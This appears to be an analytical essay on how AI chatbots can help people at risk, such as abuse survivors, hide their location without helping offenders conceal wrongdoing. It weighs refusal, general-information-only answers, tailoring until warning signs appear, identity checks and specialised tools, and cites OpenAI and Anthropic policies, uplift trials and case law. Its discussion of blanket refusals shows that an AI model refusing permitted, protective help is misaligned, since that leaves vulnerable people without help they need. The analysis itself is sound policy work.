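Helen is hiding from one man who knows her well. Someone hiding a crime may face investigators who have legal powers and more time but know nothing about him personally. The facts he needs may be harder to find, whereas everyone in the trial gets them in a pack, and a model with safeguards may refuse to help him but agree to help her. Some of these differences would make the AI's help less useful to him than to her, but it could be more useful to him if the facts were scarce and the model knew them.

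Researchers can't recruit the people they are worried about, so recruiting different participants doesn't solve this. They use students or professionals as stand-ins, and Paskov and colleagues warn that their motives and constraints differ systematically from those of real attackers. One of their interviewees added that finding no uplift on the route a study tested doesn't rule out uplift on other routes.

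An evaluator can make the protective cases harder to see whether the tailoring gain holds against a stronger adversary. Helen's ex could hire a private detective, or the profile could be of a journalist in exile whose former government is looking for her. If the gain shrinks as the adversary gets stronger, it would be unwise to assume that the full 18 points apply to someone hiding from the police. If it stays the same, that assumption becomes more reasonable, though far from certain. Direct evidence would still require private tests of harmful cases, and a good result on protective profiles is a reason to run them.

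### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to decide how large a gain must be to act on it. Gupta and colleagues require the difference to be statistically significant at 5%, after correcting for multiple comparisons, and to be at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to improve a plan they have already written. The researchers say these thresholds will probably need adjusting as models improve.

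The rule is useful because the evaluator sets it before seeing any results, and a trivial difference can't pass on the size of the trial alone. Testing revision separately also makes sense, because in at least one area the model affected new plans and existing ones in opposite directions. In the worked example, the 18-point tailoring gain would be large enough on a 100-point scale, but a 9-point gain would not.

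But the effect of a 10-point gain depends on the starting score. Suppose a plan's score is the average of its measures' chances of working. Raising each of Helen's eight measures from 90% to 98%, which nearly doubled her plan's chance of working, would add only 8 points and fail the rule. Raising each from 40% to 55% would add 15 points and pass, but the plan would still work less than 1% of the time.

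A better threshold for misuse would be measured in units of harm. Clymer and colleagues define the limit as an amount of expected harm, such as deaths per year, and calculate uplift as the risk with the AI minus the risk that already existed. They estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much work novices are willing to do.

A trial can't measure whether easier planning leads more people to attempt a harmful act, because the organisers ask everyone in it to make a plan. Suppose 100 people a year attempt such an act and 2% succeed. An AI that raises the success rate to 3% causes one more success a year. If easier planning also leads another 50 people to try, there are 4.5 successes instead of two, and most of the increase comes from those 50 people.

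Nobody knows these numbers well. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on surveys of experts, and two reasonable experts could disagree by a factor of ten about how many people would try. A threshold in points is more precise than one in units of harm, but it doesn't measure what evaluators need to know.

Protective trials can use a lower threshold because they aren't used to decide whether a model is dangerous. A large tailoring gain for Helen is good for her, but it also gives the developer a reason to test whole plans before claiming that the model gives no uplift. Ten points would be a reasonable starting threshold for that testing, since a false alarm would lead to some extra tests but nobody would lose access to a helpful model.

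## Can a model help people at risk without helping others hide wrongdoing?

A model can only partly help people at risk without also helping others hide wrongdoing. When two people send it the same words, it has to treat them alike until something else distinguishes them, and sometimes nothing does. Developers can still decide what kind of help both people get, which matters far more to some users than to others.

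The request "help me keep my location from my partner" could come from a woman preparing to leave a violent husband, or from a man under a court order to stay away from his wife who doesn't want her to know he has rented a flat on her street. It could also come from someone planning a surprise, someone having an affair, or someone who just doesn't think couples should track each other's phones. Unlike a guide, a chatbot can at least ask the user why they want to hide their location.

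### What more context can and can't reveal

A model can most easily find out what the user wants to do. To hide from her partner, she has to change her own accounts, devices and habits. If she also wants to follow his movements or read his messages, the model can treat that as a different request without judging her motives.

Even this distinction isn't clear-cut, because a survivor may ask where her ex is so that she can avoid him.

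Motives are much harder to judge, since the model has only one side of the story and a true account can sound bad. A woman planning to leave may have a second phone, a bank account her husband doesn't know about, and a plan to take the children while he is away. A man hiding from a family court could describe the same things. An abuser may also sincerely think he is the injured party, so his account contains no lie to detect. When Prakash and colleagues picked out questions an abuser might have written, they too could judge only how the questions looked.

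Tailoring gives people some reason to tell the truth, because a plan fitted to a false story may not work in the real situation. If someone hiding from investigators says he is hiding from an ex, he will get a plan for avoiding a person who knows his habits but has no legal powers. Tailoring offers no such protection when only the motive is false, as with the man on his wife's street, who really is hiding from her.

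Context can make a model much better at judging whether a user intends harm, particularly when the user openly states a harmful aim, but the model can't use it to verify a story or predict what someone will do later.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat such requests

OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call this brittle when the intent is unclear. They think it suits subjects like biology and cybersecurity especially badly, because a high-level answer is often safe when a more detailed one could help someone do harm. Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's intent. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks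 how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who could be preparing for July 4th, doing a school project or building a bomb.

Yuan and colleagues report that the new training made models safer, especially on questions like this one, and substantially more helpful. They also report that the remaining failures were less severe. They work at OpenAI and were testing their own method, but the result is believable because a partial answer helps an honest person more than a refusal does.

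For the location request, though, the high-level answer is roughly what a public guide already contains. If a model treated hiding one's location as dual-use (having both good and bad uses), it would probably leave out the advice tailored to the person.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule of this kind. In the October 2025 version, when information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts "without detailed step-by-step instructions, calculations, or strategic insights" that could increase the risk. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an update in August 2026. They describe no change to this rule, but they also mention small changes without describing them.

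The phrase "strategic insights" is the closest this rule comes to addressing tailoring. Read strictly, it could cover the order of Helen's steps, since that is strategy in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI probably didn't have her in mind. Its example is methamphetamine, where the model may give a general overview but no exact quantities, temperatures or durations. Detail there means precise facts, and a plan can be closely tailored to one person without that kind of detail. For example, "Talk to the school before you change the password" contains no numbers and would be little use to a stranger, but it could be one of the most valuable lines in Helen's plan.

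How much public availability matters depends on the rule. OpenAI tells its models not to give out private information about people even if it is somewhere online, which protects Helen from an ex who asks a chatbot for her address. But the models may translate or summarise restricted text that a user supplies, because the user already has the text and the added risk is minimal. That reasoning holds for translation but would not hold for planning, since a person can have all the facts and still lack a plan. The exception seems to allow for this, because it doesn't let the model fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details.

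The Model Spec explicitly restricts tailoring in one area, politics. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but no "tailored political persuasion", because OpenAI thinks the request might come from someone who wants to manipulate a man like him. The location request raises the same difficulty, which OpenAI handles here by withholding tailoring from everybody. A survivor would lose much more without tailored advice than the father does, since general arguments are good enough for most voters.

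Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests over very unlikely harms, assume bad intent unnecessarily, or misjudge a request as harmful because of superficial features. It also doesn't want Claude to help people who have made it plain that they mean to hurt somebody, or who are obviously dangerous. The location request alone doesn't show such an intention, so these passages favour helping.

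The standard is much stricter where many people could die. Claude should refuse to give real help with a biological weapon even if the user is probably a vaccine researcher. So Claude may help one user and refuse another it doubts just as much, because the worst outcome of the second request would be more severe.

Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about any help it holds back, rather than give a weaker answer and imply that it can do no better. This matters a lot for security advice, because if Helen gets a generic list that looks like a complete plan, she may follow it from top to bottom.

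A revised version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, its rules for users, takes effect on November 12, 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. The policy bans tracking a person's location, movements or communications without consent, and finding out who or where someone is in order to harass them. It has no general rule against hiding, only bans on helping to conceal specific things, such as child abuse or self-harm. This approach is sensible, but it gives no guidance when a request doesn't mention what the user is hiding.

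The policy also separates general information from personal advice. A business that uses Claude to give someone legal, medical or financial advice must have a qualified person review it first and must tell the recipient that AI was involved. General information is exempt if the business provides it "without applying it to the individual's circumstances". These requirements don't cover security advice, so a women's shelter could build a chatbot on Claude that tells Helen which password to change first without having to meet them. They probably would apply if the chatbot also told her what to do about her court case. Security and legal advice are hard to separate in her plan because she has to keep the shared account open until the court no longer needs it.

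Business Today reports that Anthropic's revised rules drop a blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting but keep the bans on deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data. Whether personalised targeting is allowed now depends on its purpose and method.

Both companies' rules mention tailoring, or something close to it, but neither company seems to have published a rule on tailoring security advice. Published rules also don't show how models actually behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a framework for model behaviour, and in the study of abuse questions, every system tested gave some help that an abuser could use.

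### Publishing to everyone and advising one person

American investment law distinguished between general information and advice to one person long before chatbots existed, and it still does. Christopher Lowe published newsletters about shares. After he was convicted of offences including misappropriating a client's money, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, revoked his firm's registration as an investment adviser. He kept publishing, and the SEC tried to stop him.

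In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe, who published investment newsletters. The law on investment advisers exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation, and the majority held that his newsletters were presumably exempt as long as his dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". Three other justices thought the law did cover him, but that stopping him from publishing would violate his right to free speech. They thought someone who handles a client's affairs and exercises judgement about her individual circumstances is practising a profession, which the state has more freedom to regulate.

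By that test, Helen's plan looks like personal advice, and EFF's guide looks like a publication. But the court was interpreting a law about paid investment advice. It didn't rule that anyone needs a licence to give security advice, or decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a publication, personal advice or something else.

Criminal law puts more weight on what the speaker knows. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a US federal law from 1999, it is a crime to teach anyone how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to teach this to a particular person while knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime. A chemistry lecturer who doesn't want anyone hurt commits neither offence by lecturing, but would commit the second by explaining the same thing to a student he knew planned to use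 it in an attack. The law doesn't cover advice on hiding.

Section 6 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 covers a wider range of skills, including any method or technique that someone could use for terrorism, which probably includes methods of concealment. The instructor must know that someone receiving the training intends to use it to commit or prepare terrorist acts, or to help others do so. The offence applies whether he trains particular people or gives instruction generally, so the training doesn't have to be tailored. Tailoring matters indirectly, because an instructor who fits his advice to one person will usually know more about that person's plans than a lecturer knows about his audience's.

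None of these texts settles whether an AI developer is liable for a plan its model writes. The two criminal laws depend on what a person knows or intends. The developer, unlike the model, is a person in law, but it usually learns what a conversation contains only afterwards, if at all. Neither law states whether a warning from the developer's automatic monitoring would count as knowledge. Lawsuits by victims raise separate questions about negligence and defective products, which these texts don't address.

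If courts do come to treat a developer as knowing what users tell its models, the answer to every question a model asks to tailor its advice would add to what the developer knows. A cautious legal department might then prefer a model that asks nothing and gives everybody, including Helen, the same eight tips.

### Five ways to respond

A developer has roughly five options for requests like the one about location. They cost different people different things.

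| Option | What an at-risk user loses | What someone who means harm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | All of the AI's help | The AI's help, but not public guides |
| Give general information only | Fitting and ordering | The same, though he may have more time to do this himself |
| Tailor unless there are signs of harm | Little, unless the model misreads her | The plan, if he gives himself away |
| Write full plans only for verified users or organisations | Her anonymity or the plan | The plan, unless he passes the check |
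| Offer purpose-built tools that refer people to a human | Little, if there is a tool for her and she can use it safely | Very little, if a general chatbot will still help him |

Refusing has the most effect on people who have little other help. In the earlier examples, a survivor far from any clinic would lose 45 points if the model refused, while one with a clinic nearby would lose only 5. Among people who mean harm, a man acting alone would likewise find it harder to manage without a chatbot than an armed group with foreign trainers would. A refusal may also make a frightened person think that she has done something wrong. Anthropic says that a blocked answer doesn't in itself mean the user broke the rules, but few people will have read this. Refusal is still right when someone has stated a plan to hurt somebody, or when the help could contribute to mass deaths.

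General information keeps the benefits of speed and plain language, but in the illustrative trial it would preserve only 7 of the 25 points of uplift. Developers could recover some of the rest by improving general answers in ways that don't depend on who is asking, such as always including the warning about escalation and starting with steps that are easy to undo.

This option leaves the user to combine the general answers. Someone with time and a clear head can ask ten general questions and put the answers together, but survivors often lack both. The option therefore does least to stop patient offenders, which is a serious weakness because the rule is meant to stop offenders.

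### Tailoring until there are signs of harm

The third option depends on how well warning signs distinguish people who mean harm from everyone else. In an invented example, 1,000 people send the location request, and 100 of them mean harm. A warning sign, such as a further question about the partner's movements, appears in the conversations of 60% of the people who mean harm and 5% of the others. The nearest real count is from the stalking forum that Tabassum and colleagues studied, where about 8% of the questions they sorted seemed to come from abusers, but the forum was meant for victims.

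| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 60 | 40 |
| Don't mean harm | 45 | 855 |

A model that stops tailoring its advice at the warning sign turns away 60 of the 100 people who mean harm, but 45 of the 105 people it turns away (43%) have done nothing wrong. Some of those 45 will be survivors who wanted to know where a violent man was so they could avoid him. Giving all 105 people general safety information and a hotline number would be better than refusing them outright. Most of the 45 would still get something useful, and the 60 would get little that they couldn't find in a public guide.

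The table also shows when tailoring is worthwhile. If a model tailors for everybody, 900 people benefit and 100 misuse the help, so the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the average misuser does less than nine times as much harm as the average other user gains. With the warning sign, 855 people benefit and 40 misuse the help, which raises the limit to about 21 times. That limit is easily high enough for a surprise party. Requests about hiding from a partner are much harder to judge, because tailored advice could prevent a death or contribute to one.

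The warning sign might also come late. A user could ask for help with his own phone for 20 messages and ask about his wife's in the 21st, by which point he would already have most of the plan. Many models are poor at connecting details scattered over a long conversation, so they could miss the link between two alarming remarks.

### Why identity checks suit companies better than survivors

The fourth option already exists in other fields. People can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. This makes sense for a security company, which has a registered name, customers and a professional reason for its requests, and loses nothing by revealing them.

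A survivor is in nearly the opposite position. She wants as few records as possible that connect her name with a plan to disappear, and an identity check would create one that a data leak or court order could expose. Her husband may keep her passport in his desk, and a confirmation code may arrive on a phone he can read. A check that takes three days also won't help her if she needs advice tonight.

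An identity check also wouldn't establish who is in danger, because an abuser could pass it too. A survivor might have to produce a police report or a protection order to show that she is at risk, but many survivors never go to the police. In some couples, each partner accuses the other. Identity checks pose a further problem for activists whose adversary is the government that issues their passports.

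Verifying organisations is more promising. A shelter could have an account with full access, and its advocates could use it for a client without typing her name. The shelter could also give clients single-use codes that prove only that a trusted organisation handed them out. A client could then use the tool at night, from a safe device, without showing anyone her passport. But she would first have to reach the shelter, and a chatbot is most valuable to people who can't. Small groups and informal networks might also fail a check designed for companies.

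### Tools for one group, with a person at the end

Tools built for a specific group, such as JESS for journalists, can use vetted documents and keep fewer records than a general chatbot. They can also refer users to a human when needed. But people outside the intended audience can use these tools too. For example, an abuser can open a survivors' chatbot such as Ruth or Aimee as easily as a survivor can.

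These tools take a long time to build, and each one serves one group, often in one country. A person who belongs to no recognised group, or to three at once as Helen does, may find nothing made for her. Visiting them can also be risky, because a husband who checks his wife's browser history will learn a great deal if he finds a survivors' chatbot there. He will learn almost nothing from seeing a general chatbot that she also uses for recipes.

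The best part of this option is that it connects the person with a human, if someone answers. A hotline number is little help to a woman who can't speak because her partner is in the next room, or who has already called and waited an hour.

General chatbots need a policy even if purpose-built tools exist, because many people will ask a general chatbot anyway. The third option is probably the best of the five for these chatbots when misuse would hurt one person or a few, and they can fall back to general information when something looks wrong. Refusal makes sense when the user states a harmful intent or asks about weapons that could kill many people. This judgement depends on harms that nobody has measured, and someone who thinks harmful users are common or hard to spot could reasonably prefer to stop at general information.

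### Do the two groups gain equally?

The sum of 900 and 100 is a count of people and doesn't measure how much each of them gained from the plan. There is an appealing argument that tailoring helps a survivor more than an offender who receives the same plan, because partial protection is still worth having for a survivor. If five of her eight measures work, her bank account may be safe and her evidence saved, even if her ex learns where she works. An offender may need every measure to work, because one mistake can lead the police to him.

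A simple calculation shows when the argument is right. We take the survivor's protection to be the share of her eight measures that work, and the offender's to be the chance that all eight work. As before, we assume the measures are independent. We also assume that better advice raises each measure's chance of working by ten percentage points.

| Each measure's chance of working | Gain if partial protection counts | Gain if everything must hold |
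|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 50% | 10 points | 0.3 points |
| From 80% to 90% | 10 points | 26 points |

The argument holds easily when plans are poor, since the person who needs every measure to work gains almost nothing, but with good plans he gains more than twice as much as the survivor. With eight measures, he starts to gain more than she does when each one works about 74% of the time. If current models write plans below that level, survivors get most of the benefit for now, but their advantage will shrink as models improve and could then reverse. A developer that relied on this advantage to justify tailoring today would have to check it again with each new model.

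The two descriptions don't fit everyone, either. A survivor who makes the location request needs every precaution to work, because one leak can reveal her address. Some offenders gain from partial success, such as one who only needs to stay hidden for an afternoon. Delay also helps both groups, since six months could be enough for Helen to get past her court hearing or for an offender to leave the country.

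Survivors are also less able to recover from a mistake. An offender who hasn't yet done anything can drop a plan that looks weak and wait. Helen can't choose when she is stalked, and she can't afford to move again if her plan fails. Suppose a model gives her ten steps, nine of which are right and add one unit of safety each. If the tenth reduces her safety by more than nine units, she would have been safer following none of them. A step that reveals her address to a violent man could easily do that much harm.

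A mistake in a model's plan may get a survivor hurt, but when the plan is for an offender, the same mistake may protect other people by getting him caught. Developers can't sensibly keep models unreliable for that reason, since that would endanger survivors, but making plans more accurate will remove some of this accidental protection.

One better way to help survivors more than offenders is for the model to build its plans around people like judges, advocates and school staff by default. Helen's plan has her save evidence for a judge, check the risky steps with an advocate and tell the school who may collect her son. These steps make her safer and catch some of the model's mistakes before they can hurt her, but they are no use to a man who has to avoid judges, advocates and schools. A model that planned this way would not have to guess whether a survivor or an offender was asking. The approach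 would work less well for an activist hiding from her own government, because she may have to avoid the courts and the police too.
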